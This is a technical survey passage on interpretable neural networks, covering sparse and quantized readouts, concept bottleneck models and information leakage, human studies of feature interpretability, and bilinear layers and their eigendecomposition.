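The second experiment used satellite images of floods. A standard network, SegNet, learned from labels that marked every pixel as water or not. The PiNet had the same encoder and decoder but learned only from the total number of pixels of each type in an image. It predicted those totals by adding up its coefficients, without multiplying them by pixel values.

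| Measure | SegNet | PiNet |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the true water area (IoU) | 0.332 | 0.256 |
| Share of water detected | 90.4% | 80.2% |
| Overlap with the true dry area (IoU) | 0.814 | 0.819 |
| Average error in water area, in pixels | 2,582 | 1,110 |

The PiNet found most of the water without being trained on its location. It also estimated the area much better, as expected, because it was trained to do so. A map with the right amount of water in the wrong places would have produced the same totals and the same training loss, so the sum can't explain why the PiNet put the water roughly where it belonged. That must have come from the decoder and from an encoder that other researchers had already trained on satellite data.

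## Decisions that rest on a few named units

ResNet-50 ends in 2,048 units. It is usually trained on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, so its readout has just over two million weights. Each weight is exact, but nobody can check them all, and reading only the largest ones can mislead. In *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021) kept only the ten units with the largest weights for each class, and accuracy fell from 74.03% to 58.46%. When they dropped those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 55.22%, so the units left off a top-ten list provide almost as much usable evidence as the units on it.

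### Fitting a sparse readout

Wong and colleagues left the network's units alone and fitted a new readout with few non-zero weights, using a standard statistical method called the elastic net. For a single numerical output y, it chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimize

(1/2N) × Σ (b + w·x − y)² + λ × [(1 − α)/2 × Σ w(j)² + α × Σ |w(j)|].

The first sum is the squared error over N training examples, where x lists the unit activations, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. The bracket is a penalty on the weights, where λ sets the penalty's strength and α sets the balance between the weights' squared and absolute sizes. Classifiers use the same penalty with a classification loss.

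The penalty on absolute sizes can make weights exactly zero. If the units are uncorrelated and a unit has a positive covariance r with the target, its best weight is (r − λα)/(1 + λ(1 − α)) when r is greater than λα, and zero otherwise. With λ = 0.2 and α = 0.5, units with covariances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.08 get weights of 0.45, 0.18 and 0. A purely squared penalty of the same strength would give 0.5, 0.25 and 0.07, so every unit would stay on the list. The squared part still helps because, like weight decay, it makes correlated units share weight.

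Wong and colleagues started with the regularization strength λ so high that every weight was zero, then lowered it in steps to produce readouts ranging from all-zero to dense. They chose the sparsest readout whose accuracy on held-out data was within 5% of the best. For ImageNet, that readout used about 20 units per class.

| Task | Full readout | Full, largest weights only | Sparse readout | Sparse, largest weights only |
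|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.03% | 58.46% | 72.24% | 69.78% |
| Ten kinds of scene | 83.30% | 83.60% | 77.40% | 77.40% |
| Film reviews | 91.51% | 53.10% | 90.37% | 90.37% |
| Toxic comments | 83.33% | 55.35% | 82.47% | 82.33% |
| Insulting comments | 72.72% | 50.00% | 77.14% | 75.80% |

"Largest weights only" means ten units per class for images and five for text. On the text tasks, the top five units of a full readout score little better than guessing (about 50%) by themselves, while the top five of a sparse readout score almost as well as the whole readout. The scene classifier is an exception, because its full readout did just as well with ten units and sparsity lowered its score by six points.

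A sparse readout is a new classifier built on an existing network's units, so what it reveals may not hold for the original classifier. Wong and colleagues found a case where it did, in a language model that other researchers had trained to stop treating mentions of religion or nationality as signs of toxicity. The sparse readout's units for "not toxic" responded heavily to such words, which suggested that the training had gone too far and made the model treat them as signs that a comment was not toxic. Adding the word "christianity" to toxic comments changed the sparse classifier's answer to non-toxic 74.4% of the time and the original classifier's 62.2% of the time, although the fault was much harder to see in the original's weights.

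### Five units per class

Twenty units is still a lot to keep in mind, but the elastic net does badly with fewer. With five per class, its ImageNet accuracy is 58.0%. A group at Leibniz University Hannover avoids this problem by choosing a short readout, fixing it, and retraining the layers underneath so that the units adapt to it.

The SLDD-Model (2022) uses 50 units in total and an average of five per class. *Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) restricts the weights to three values, so that a unit counts for a class, counts against it or has no effect. Training alternates between choosing the weights and retraining the units. *QPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) gives every class exactly five units, each with a weight of 1, so a class score is the sum of five activations.

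QPM chooses the 50 units and the sets of five by solving one large optimization problem. It favours units that correlate with their classes, differ from one another and respond to a small part of the picture. No two classes may have the same five. The 50 units allow about 2.1 million possible sets, far more than needed for the 200 species in CUB, a standard collection of bird photographs.

When each class rests on a few units, two classes are easy to compare. QPM's lists for the Shiny Cowbird and the Bronzed Cowbird share four units, so the choice between them depends only on the units they don't share, and the difference is the Bronzed Cowbird's red eye. QPM also separates Rottweilers from Dobermans by the head alone, so a reader could predict that it might misclassify a Doberman in a photograph that doesn't show the head. QPM did label one such Doberman a Rottweiler.

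Such pairs were rare in QPM, so *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) required many similar classes to share all but one unit. The table gives its results for ResNet-50 on birds, car models and ImageNet.

| Readout | Units per class | Units in total | Birds | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 2,048 | 2,048 | 86.6% | 92.1% | 76.1% |
| Elastic net | 5 | 807 to 1,627 | 78.0% | 86.8% | 58.0% |
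| SLDD-Model | 5 on average | 50 | 84.5% | 91.1% | 72.7% |
| Q-SENN | 5 on average | 50 | 84.7% | 91.5% | 74.3% |
| QPM | 5 | 50 | 85.1% | 91.8% | 74.2% |
| CHiQPM | 5 | 50 | 85.3% | 91.9% | 75.3% |

When a prediction is uncertain, CHiQPM can also output a set of similar classes by going back up the list of units they share. If the set must include the right bird 88% of the time, it averages 1.22 species, only slightly larger than the 1.16 for a standard method that offers no explanation. At 95%, the sets are much larger than the standard method's, averaging 9.05 species against 2.41.

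The newest version loses no accuracy on the two specialist datasets. *DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) added a few trainable layers and a QPM readout to DINOv2, a large image network trained without labels, and left DINOv2 itself unchanged. DINO-QPM reached 88.3% accuracy on birds and 94.0% on cars, compared with 87.9% and 91.7% for an ordinary linear readout on DINOv2's summary of each image. Cutting DINO-QPM's readout to four units per class out of 40 changed neither of its figures.

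### Where the work goes

When the last step is simple, the layers below it can make the whole decision, as in self-explaining networks. If each class has its own unit, for example, the only explanation for the answer "Bronzed Cowbird" is that the Bronzed Cowbird unit was on. PIP-Net, a network that learns typical image patches, has this problem to some extent, since some of its units have 99% of their activation on a single class. The Hannover designs avoid it by having fewer units than classes, which forces classes to share units.

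A sparse readout can shift some of the computation into earlier layers, which are as hard to interpret as any others. In DINO-QPM, adding layers between DINOv2 and the units made no measurable difference to accuracy with a full readout, but raised it a great deal with a sparse one. The most likely reason is that the added layers combined features in ways the sparse readout no longer could.

However, retraining can improve what the units respond to. TravelingBirds is a version of the bird photographs in which each species has a typical background during training but not in the test. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 39.4% on it and the five-unit elastic net scored 36.0%, so a shorter readout by itself didn't help. The SLDD-Model and Q-SENN, which retrain the units, scored 64.1% and 67.3%. Norrenbrock and colleagues think that units shared between many species are less likely to respond to any one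 species' background.

### Concept bottlenecks

These units have no names, but in a concept bottleneck model, which Pang Wei Koh and colleagues described in 2020, the units are named before training. Each training picture is labeled with its class and with concepts such as "black wings". One part of the network predicts the concepts, and a simple readout predicts the class from those predictions.

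Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, set out three ways to train one. In independent training, the readout learns from the true concept labels and never sees the network's predictions. In sequential training, it learns from the predictions of a finished concept network. Joint training fits both parts together by minimizing

λ × concept loss + class loss.

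If λ is zero, this is an ordinary network, and the "black wings" unit can mean anything.

When hidden units are named, people can intervene by changing their values. For example, a radiologist who sees bone spurs on an X-ray can set the "bone spurs" unit to 1, and the readout will recalculate the diagnosis.

But naming a unit doesn't guarantee that it responds to the feature it is named after. In Norrenbrock and colleagues' comparison for Q-SENN, a jointly trained bottleneck scored 82.2% on the ordinary bird photographs and 36.9% on TravelingBirds, where the backgrounds are changed. The bottleneck did slightly worse on TravelingBirds than the ordinary network with no named units, so it must have been relying on the backgrounds too.

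### Leakage

A concept unit leaks when it carries information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose a network has to tell zebras from tigers, and its only concept is "stripes". Both animals have stripes, so the concept alone can't distinguish them. But the unit could output 0.97 for zebras and 0.91 for tigers. Both values round to 1, so the unit looks perfectly accurate, but a readout that computes 100 × (stripes − 0.94) gets 3 for zebras and −3 for tigers.

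Because of this, correcting a unit's output can turn a right answer into a wrong one. For example, the unit might output 0.3 for a tiger in long grass. The score is −64, so the classifier correctly answers "tiger". A person notices that the unit has missed the stripes and sets it to 1. The score rises to 6, and the answer changes to "zebra".

Parisini and colleagues give a medical example. A network recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. Treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which none of the concepts covers. The "grade" unit may come to encode signs of spread, and a doctor who corrects the grade would then unknowingly change the network's information about spread too.

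Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Concepts-task leakage is the extra information that a predicted concept gives about the class, compared with the true concept. If zebras and tigers are equally common, the true "stripes" label carries zero bits about the class and the leaky unit carries one. Interconcept leakage is the same comparison for pairs of concepts. They found that these scores predicted how models would respond to interventions better than earlier measures did. They trace leakage to missing concepts, weak concept training, a readout of the wrong form, and concept representations with too much room for other information.

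A low concepts-task score doesn't guarantee that a model's concepts explain its decisions. In a small comparison in *Measuring What Matters* (2026), with one training run per model, an ordinary concept bottleneck scored 0.052 and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept by a list of numbers, scored 0.098. A design called ECBM scored only 0.002 because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts, so its concepts are clean but don't explain the decision.

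Other tests measure accuracy. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains a classifier on only the concepts least related to the class. If it does better with the predicted concepts than with the true ones, the predictions must contain extra information. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) shuffles the concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance if the decision depends on what they mean. By this test, a popular design that needs no human concept labels leaks strongly, while the paper's own design shows no sign of leaking.

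The simplest remedy is a hard bottleneck, which rounds each concept to 0 or 1 before passing it to the readout. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc limit on the information that gets through. Rounding would stop the leak in the zebra example, but the classifier would then have to guess.

For this reason, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is worth having. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model can't reliably identify reptiles from a list without "scales", and in his experiments on birds, shorter lists hurt designs that limit leakage the most. He proposes training models to predict well even after someone corrects every concept, so that extra information can raise accuracy without making interventions less effective.

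This is a good argument for allowing leakage in a tool that people will correct, but a weaker one if the aim is to explain decisions. Espinosa Zarlenga says that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. That doesn't seem right for a hard bottleneck with a linear readout, because its answer follows entirely from the listed concepts. Missing concepts reduce its accuracy but don't prevent a full explanation of its predictions.

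### Whether people can recognize the units

A list of five units explains little if nobody can tell what they respond to. The Hannover papers mostly assess their units with automatic measures. One of these, contrastiveness, checks whether a unit's activations fall into two separate groups, roughly "on" and "off", and DINO-QPM scores 100% on it. A unit could pass this check and still switch on for two unrelated things. Norrenbrock and colleagues say in the QPM paper that units with several meanings probably remain and are hard to measure.

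Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, asked people instead. They compared six vision transformers, which are image networks built like language models. Two were trained on labelled pictures, and the other four were foundation models, trained on broad data for general use. Because a single unit can have several meanings, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activations as a few active features out of several thousand. Their results therefore apply to these features, not to single units.

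Participants saw nine pictures that strongly activated a feature, heatmaps of where it responded, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. In one task they clicked where they thought the feature would respond in a new picture. In the other they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The study collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed the about 13,400 that came from the 377 people who passed its quality checks.

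| Model | Training | Pointing score (chance is 50) | Fit of description to pictures | Agreement between people | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
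| SigLIP | Foundation | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models did worse at both tasks than ViT-B, the label-trained model of the same size. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it came last on pointing and agreement, which suggests that feeling confident about a feature is a poor sign of understanding it.

Part of the gap may come from the labels. A network trained to sort pictures into named categories is likely to develop features close to those categories. Such features are easy to recognize and name but, as with one unit per class, can explain little.

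Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and performance at classifying images, outlining objects or grouping the parts of an object. They conclude that interpretability is largely independent of capability. But with six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 in either direction to be significant. The correlations with classification ran from −0.48 to −0.60, and one with outlining objects was −0.77, so the study could easily have missed a real trade-off. Scores did rise with locality, the degree to which a feature's response concentrates in a small area. The correlation between locality and pointing was 0.91.

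DINO-QPM builds on DINOv2, the model with the lowest pointing score. It retrains its own units to respond in small areas, which may well help. The same two tasks would be a good test of this.

### Whether people can predict or correct the classifier

Wong and colleagues directly tested whether people could predict a classifier's decisions from a few of its units. They showed people synthetic images representing five units that the classifier used for an unnamed class, along with the units' weights, and asked them to pick which of three photographs the classifier scored highest for that class. People were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse readout and 35.6% with the full readout, where chance is 33.3%. When the correct photograph showed something from another class, they were still right 57.3% of the time with the sparse readout, so they weren't just recognizing the object.

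The test used a version of the network trained to resist tiny malicious changes to images, which makes its units easier to picture. Its sparse readout used 39 units per class and was 57.65% accurate, compared with 20 units and 72% for the other version. People therefore saw about an eighth of the units listed for each class, and the result may not carry over to ordinary networks.

Multiple-choice tests can also make an explanation seem more useful than it is. In earlier studies, people looked at example pictures for a unit and chose which of two new pictures would activate it. Colin and colleagues repeated this with uninformative examples, so people should have scored 50%. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a transformer, apparently by ruling out the picture that looked wrong. Correcting for this reversed the order of the two networks in the earlier results. Wong and colleagues'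 full readout partly checked for the same problem, since people did hardly better than chance with it.

There is less evidence about correcting a classifier. Wong and colleagues could fix more than 30% of the sparse ImageNet classifier's mistakes by setting one unit to zero in each case. When they showed people a misclassified picture and the top unit for the wrong answer, people saw that unit's pattern in the picture 70.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for a random unit. So people can often see what misled the classifier, but Wong and colleagues didn't ask them to find or fix the mistake themselves. For concept bottlenecks, the usual measure of correction replaces the predicted concepts with the dataset's own labels, so it only simulates correction by a person who never gets a concept wrong.

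Being able to predict a model's output doesn't necessarily make people better at using the model. In experiments with 3,800 participants, published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had people estimate apartment prices with help from a linear model. Those who could see the weights of a model with only two inputs were better at predicting its output, but no more inclined to follow its predictions. People who could see a model's weights were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

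## Units that act in combination: bilinear layers

A readout adds up one contribution per unit, so it can't express a decision in which one unit's effect depends on another unit's value. Suppose a classifier has to spot negative remarks using two units. The first is 1 if the remark contains "not" and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 for "bad" and 0 for "good".

| Remark | "Not" unit | "Bad" unit | Negative? |
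|---|---|---|---|
| good | 0 | 0 | no |
| bad | 0 | 1 | yes |
| not good | 1 | 0 | yes |
| not bad | 1 | 1 | no |

The remark is negative when exactly one unit is on, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Suppose the score starts at a constant c, "not" adds p to it, and "bad" adds q. The two negative remarks score c + q and c + p, which total 2c + p + q. The two positive remarks score c and c + p + q, which have the same total. The negative remarks therefore can't both score above a cut-off while the positive ones both score below it. Replacing the weights with curves wouldn't help, because each unit takes only two values here.

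Adding a product solves the problem. The score "not" + "bad" − 2 × "not" × "bad" is 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four remarks. The sum of two ReLU units, ReLU("not" − "bad") + ReLU("bad" − "not"), gives the same four scores. But no single weight in this sum measures the interaction, and a reader has to work out which ReLUs are on for each remark.

### Interactions in ordinary networks

*Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) was an early attempt to find interactions between inputs from the weights of ordinary networks. Its method relies on the fact that two inputs can interact only if both feed into the same hidden unit. For each unit in the first hidden layer, the method takes the smaller of the two inputs' weights, ignoring signs, and multiplies it by an upper limit on how strongly the unit can affect the output. It then adds up the results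 over these units.

On ten artificial formulas, the method separated interacting pairs from the rest with an average score of 0.92, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. A much slower method based on decision trees scored 0.87. In data on California house prices, the new method picked out longitude and latitude as an interacting pair, which makes sense because prices depend on the exact location.

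However, ignoring signs can produce false positives. The network ReLU(h1 − h2) − ReLU(h2 − h1) always equals h1 − h2, so it has no interaction, yet it gets the same score as the XOR network above. Tsang and colleagues penalized large weights during training, which makes such wasteful pairs of units less likely.

A single score per pair also leaves out a lot, because in an ordinary network the interaction between two inputs can change with the rest of the input. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in many kinds of network, two inputs interact strongly when few or many other inputs are present, and weakly when the number is in between. In language models, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* measures how often two components of the weights both contribute heavily to the same hidden unit. This requires running the model on text, and the paper calls the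 measure crude and imprecise.

### Multiplication instead of ReLU

A bilinear layer replaces the ReLU with multiplication:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries of two lists. Each hidden unit has two sets of weights, one from W and one from V. It computes two weighted sums of the inputs and multiplies them. With two inputs h1 and h2, a unit computes

(a1h1 + a2h2)(b1h1 + b2h2) = a1b1h1² + (a1b2 + a2b1)h1h2 + a2b2h2².

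An expression like this, in which every term is a square or a product of two inputs, is a quadratic form. Its coefficients fit into a table called an interaction matrix, with aibj in row i and column j. The entries a1b2 and a2b1 both multiply h1h2, so only their sum affects the output. Replacing each with their average makes the matrix symmetric without changing the output.

For each class, the readout then multiplies each unit's matrix by its readout weight and adds the results to give one matrix Q. The class score is xᵀQx for every input x, so each pair of input values has a fixed interaction, whatever else the input contains. Lee Sharkey suggested in 2023 that this property would make bilinear layers easier to interpret.

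A matrix for a picture of 784 pixels still has about 308,000 distinct entries. Eigendecomposition makes it more manageable by rewriting the score as

λ(1)(v(1)·x)² + λ(2)(v(2)·x)² + …

Each eigenvector v is a pattern of length 1 at right angles to the others, and v·x measures how well the input matches it. The size of the eigenvalue λ sets how strongly a match counts, and its sign sets whether the match raises or lowers the score. No term mixes two patterns, so the interactions between inputs are now written as separate contributions, one from each pattern.

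The symmetric matrix for the product h1 × h2 has zeros on the diagonal and 1/2 in the other two entries. When h1 = 2 and h2 = 3, the product breaks down as follows.

| Eigenvector v | Eigenvalue λ | v·x | λ(v·x)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | 1/2 | 5/√2 | 6.25 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | −1/2 | −1/√2 | −0.25 |

The terms add up to 6, as they should. Attribution methods divide this 6 between the two units, but different methods give different shares. The eigendecomposition instead divides it between two patterns, "both are large" and "they differ".

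XOR needs only one pattern, because ("not" − "bad")² gives the right answer for all four remarks. Squaring removes the sign, so inputs that point in opposite directions along an eigenvector give the same result.

For the same reason, a plain bilinear layer gives x and −x the same output. Adding constants b and c fixes this:

(Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c) = (Wx ⊙ Vx) + (c ⊙ Wx + b ⊙ Vx) + b ⊙ c.

The first part contains the interactions, the second is linear, and the third is constant. The algebra still works because adding constants is equivalent to giving the layer an extra input that always equals 1.

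### Digits and clothes

In *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) trained networks with one bilinear layer on small images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and of clothes. They computed each class's eigenvectors from the weights and displayed them as images.

The leading eigenvectors for digits looked like whole digits or characteristic strokes. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive ones detected the horizontal top stroke in different positions, and the next two detected the bottom of the digit. Negative eigenvectors tended to mark strokes that would turn the digit into another one. For example, a digit with the pattern in the strongest negative eigenvector for 4 would probably be a 9. For clothes, the eigenvectors mostly detected edges, such as the gap between trouser legs.

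The same terms can explain single predictions. One badly drawn 5 matched the positive patterns for 5, 6 and 8 about equally well. The network still classified it correctly, because the negative patterns lowered the scores for 6 and 8 much more than the score for 5.

Very few eigenvectors matter to the network's accuracy. In an earlier workshop paper, *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) kept only ten of the 300 eigenvectors for each digit and lost less than one percentage point of accuracy. This result is far better than that from keeping the ten largest readout weights per class on ImageNet, but MNIST is much easier, and even a linear classifier does well on it.

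The eigenvectors also revealed overfitting, which is when a network learns accidental features of its training pictures. When nothing was done to prevent this, the network gave large weights to pixels near the edge of the picture, where digits rarely reach. An engineer could have spotted the problem without running the network on test pictures. Adding random noise to the training pictures removed these weights and made the patterns look more like digits. Dropout, a common remedy that switches off random units during training, had little effect.

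Pearce and colleagues decomposed each digit's score separately. This is a weakness because, as with readout weights, adding the same matrix to all ten classes' matrices changes the eigenvectors but not the predictions. Their heavy weight decay should have kept any such shared part small, and subtracting the ten matrices' mean from each would remove it.

### Adversarial masks and a hidden rule

If an eigenvector describes what the network computes, it should predict how the network responds to untested images. Pearce and colleagues tested this by using the weights to construct masks, faint patterns that make a network misclassify any digit they are added to.

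The eigenvectors of different digits overlap, so adding the "3" eigenvector to a picture could also raise the scores of other digits. The researchers therefore calculated masks that each matched one of the leading eigenvectors and none of the others. The masks didn't look like digits, but they lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and pushed answers towards the chosen digit. In the overfitted network, a mask confined to the nearly unused pixels around the edge was enough. These results are stronger evidence than the pictures of strokes because they don't depend on judging what a pattern looks like.

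They also used a puzzle that Stephen Casper set for interpretability researchers in 2023. The challenge was to find the secret rule that a network had learned for labeling MNIST images "true" or "false". The correct label was "true" if an image resembled one particular image of a 1, or that image with black and white swapped. The earlier solution required the data, a hint and considerable ingenuity.

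Pearce and colleagues couldn't decompose the original network, so they trained a bilinear one on the same rule. Without using any input images, they found that its weights had one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector showed the target image.

The puzzle suits the method unusually well, though. If pixel values are measured from mid-grey, swapping black and white gives the exact negative of the original image, and a squared match has the same value for both. The secret rule is therefore almost a single eigenvector with a cut-off. To learn the cut-off, the network also needed the constants b and c, which the paper's other networks did not use. A rule such as "the digit contains a closed loop" would have been a harder test.

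### Negation in a language model

In a language model, the inputs to a bilinear layer are hidden activations instead of pixels, so drawing an eigenvector doesn't show what it means. Pearce and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the layers' inputs and outputs, then used the bilinear weights to calculate how pairs of input features produce each output feature.

The main example comes from a six-layer transformer with 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. One output feature in the fourth layer responds to words like "not" and "never" and makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next. The weights show that it needs input from both negation features and features that favour negative words, since neither kind has much effect alone.

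The feature's matrix has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and the same structure as the product h1 × h2. A sentiment feature alone matches both eigenvectors about equally, so the two terms cancel. When a negation feature is added, the positive term becomes much larger than the negative one. Together, the two terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, and 0.76 where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation unexplained. The researchers also say they cherry-picked this circuit.

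This result depends on data in a way that the digit results don't. The interactions come from the weights, but the features they connect come from autoencoders trained on activations from about 150 million pieces of text. The features' names also come from inspecting the text that activated them.

How simple the interactions look also depends on how long the autoencoder was trained, even when the model's weights are the same. In three language models, an approximation using only two eigenvectors had a correlation above 0.75 with the activations of most output features, measured where each feature was active. But in one of these models, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error barely changed.

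### The cost in performance

Most current language models use gated layers, which also multiply two weighted sums but first pass one of them through an activation function. SwiGLU, the most common kind, uses the Swish function, z × sigmoid(βz), and ReGLU uses a ReLU. In 2020, Noam Shazeer found that bilinear layers did better than ordinary ReLU layers and only slightly worse than SwiGLU. Pearce and colleagues repeated the comparison with gated layers in a small transformer. The table gives the loss, where lower is better.

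| Training budget | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

A SwiGLU network reached the bilinear network's final loss with 6% less data, but bilinear layers run faster, so the difference almost disappeared when training time was equal. The bilinear network's lower data efficiency matters mainly when data are scarce.

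An existing model can also be converted. When β is zero, Swish halves its input, and the layer becomes bilinear. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to zero in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, while training it on 400 million more pieces of text. Its loss ended about 0.05 higher than that of an unconverted copy given the same extra training. As with NeuroView, the converted network is a new one, so an explanation of it may not hold for the original.

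Such analysis is still uncommon, even though the drawbacks are small. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a survey by Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), lists only a handful of recent works that analyse language models in terms of this kind of multiplicative structure.

### What happens with depth

Each bilinear layer multiplies its inputs in pairs, so each added layer doubles the degree of the polynomial. One layer gives products of two inputs, two give products of up to four, and L layers give products of up to 2^L. For a 784-pixel image, two layers allow about 16 billion different terms and three allow about 3.7 billion billion, so the polynomial is still exact but too long to write out.

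The decomposition can also proceed one layer at a time. Pearce and colleagues started from a class score, found the eigenvectors in the top layer, and treated each one as an output of the layer below, with its own eigenvectors. This produces a tree of eigenvectors. With 300 at each step, two layers give 90,000 patterns per class and three give 27 million. Patterns at the bottom interact again in the layer above, which squares a sum that contains them.

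In a two-layer digit network, most of this tree was negligible. Each digit typically had one important positive branch and one important negative branch. For the digit 6, the positive branch contained sharp lines specific to a 6, while the negative branch included a vague 6-like shape. The researchers suggest that a picture only roughly resembling a 6 triggers the vague shape, which lowers the score, while a true 6 triggers the sharp lines strongly enough to outweigh it. They didn't test this explanation. They also doubt that the tree would be useful for large models.

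*Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) instead simplifies all the layers together. Its χ-nets are stacks of bilinear layers, each with a constant input of 1 so that the network can also use lower-degree terms. After training, an algorithm rewrites each layer in terms of perpendicular directions without changing the network's output. It then works down from the output, ranking each layer's directions by their importance to the whole polynomial and dropping the least important.

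They tested χ-nets on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers.

| Number of layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| One | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| Two | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| Three | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| Four | 86.5% | 88.0% |

The χ-nets were about two points less accurate at most depths, although the paper's abstract describes the accuracy as equal. In the three-layer network, the algorithm could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. Analysing each layer separately suggested that the network used 83 to 229 effective dimensions at each stage. Analysing the layers together lowered the estimate to between 2 and 13, so most of what a single layer computed made little difference to the final answer.

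The first two layers were also nearly linear. About 90% of the weight in their interaction matrices, measured by overall size, was on products with the constant 1, which are not interactions between pixels. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors directly to the pixels, where they looked like typical digits.

This finding is useful, but it makes the experiment less informative about depth. A three-layer network with two nearly linear layers works much like a one-layer network, and the one-layer χ-net was only 1.6 points less accurate. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper networks, with more complicated interactions between layers, to be harder to interpret. Width is also a practical limit, because the memory required grows with the cube of the number of units, and a layer of 4,096 units requires storing about 69 billion numbers.

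### Bilinear attention

A transformer also needs a polynomial version of attention. Ordinary attention gives each pair of words a score and uses softmax, which is not a polynomial, to turn the scores into shares. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) define bilinear attention, which computes two scores for each pair with separate weights and multiplies them. Each score is a product of two terms, one from each word, so the product of the two scores has degree four. Multiplying by the information that attention copies between the words raises the degree to five.

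A bilinear layer after that doubles the degree to ten. Twelve such blocks, as many as in the small version of the language model GPT-2, would give a polynomial of degree one trillion. Some quantities, such as an overall measure of similarity between two networks, can still be calculated exactly, because the calculation can proceed layer by layer without writing out the polynomial.

Riggs (2026), in *Tensor transformer variants are surprisingly performant*, trained language models with about 500 million parameters and found that the bilinear version needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. He puts the true difference between 15% worse and 10% better. Smaller models did much worse, which he attributes to training settings tuned for softmax. His models also used a non-polynomial rescaling of some quantities inside attention, so the exact algebra does not cover a small part of each network.

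These models have proved easier to train than to interpret. In a later post, *If you're interpreting less than 1B parameter models* (2026), Riggs recommends polynomial transformers to other researchers but says he can't yet interpret one the size of GPT-2 small and is finding even toy tasks difficult.

A polynomial network can be useful even if nobody can read its weights directly. *Reading Why* (2026) scores the words in a text with integrated gradients, which average the slope of the class score along a path from a baseline to the input. For a polynomial, a finite number of points along the path gives this average exactly. Replacing the bilinear layer with one using GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, changed accuracy little, from 79.0% to 77.1%. But the word scores no longer added up exactly to the class score, and in the worst case they were off by 6. The word ranked first changed the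 answer in 27% of cases instead of 45%, and agreement with human annotators fell from 0.53 to 0.46. The bilinear layer thus gives more reliable scores for individual texts, but not an account of the weights that holds for every text.

### Bilinear autoencoders

Bilinear layers can also help examine ordinary networks. A standard sparse autoencoder describes a network's activations with features that each correspond to a single direction. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) use quadratic forms as features, so one feature can cover a curved shape such as a circle. Their autoencoder reconstructs the product of every pair of activations rather than the activations themselves.

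They trained three versions on a small model from the Qwen 3.5 family. Reconstruction was worst when features were limited to one squared direction, better when they combined a few directions, and best when they were unrestricted. One feature covered uses of the word "drug", arranged between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol.

The unrestricted features were more accurate but harder to read. In the layer Dooms and colleagues examined most closely, most of the restricted features could be described with five directions each, but most unrestricted features needed nearly all the available directions. The restricted features were therefore readable because of the limit on how many directions each could combine, not simply because they were quadratic forms. The weights are exact, but they belong to the autoencoder, which learned them from the language model's activations on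 text. Dooms and colleagues leave to future work the ablations that would test whether the language model uses these features.

### Eigenvectors or units

A bilinear network's hidden units depend partly on how the network is written. One unit can compute h1 × h2, or two units can compute (h1 + h2)²/4 and −(h1 − h2)²/4, which add up to the same thing. Both versions have the same interaction matrix and eigenvectors, which is a good reason to prefer eigenvectors to hidden units when explaining a class score.

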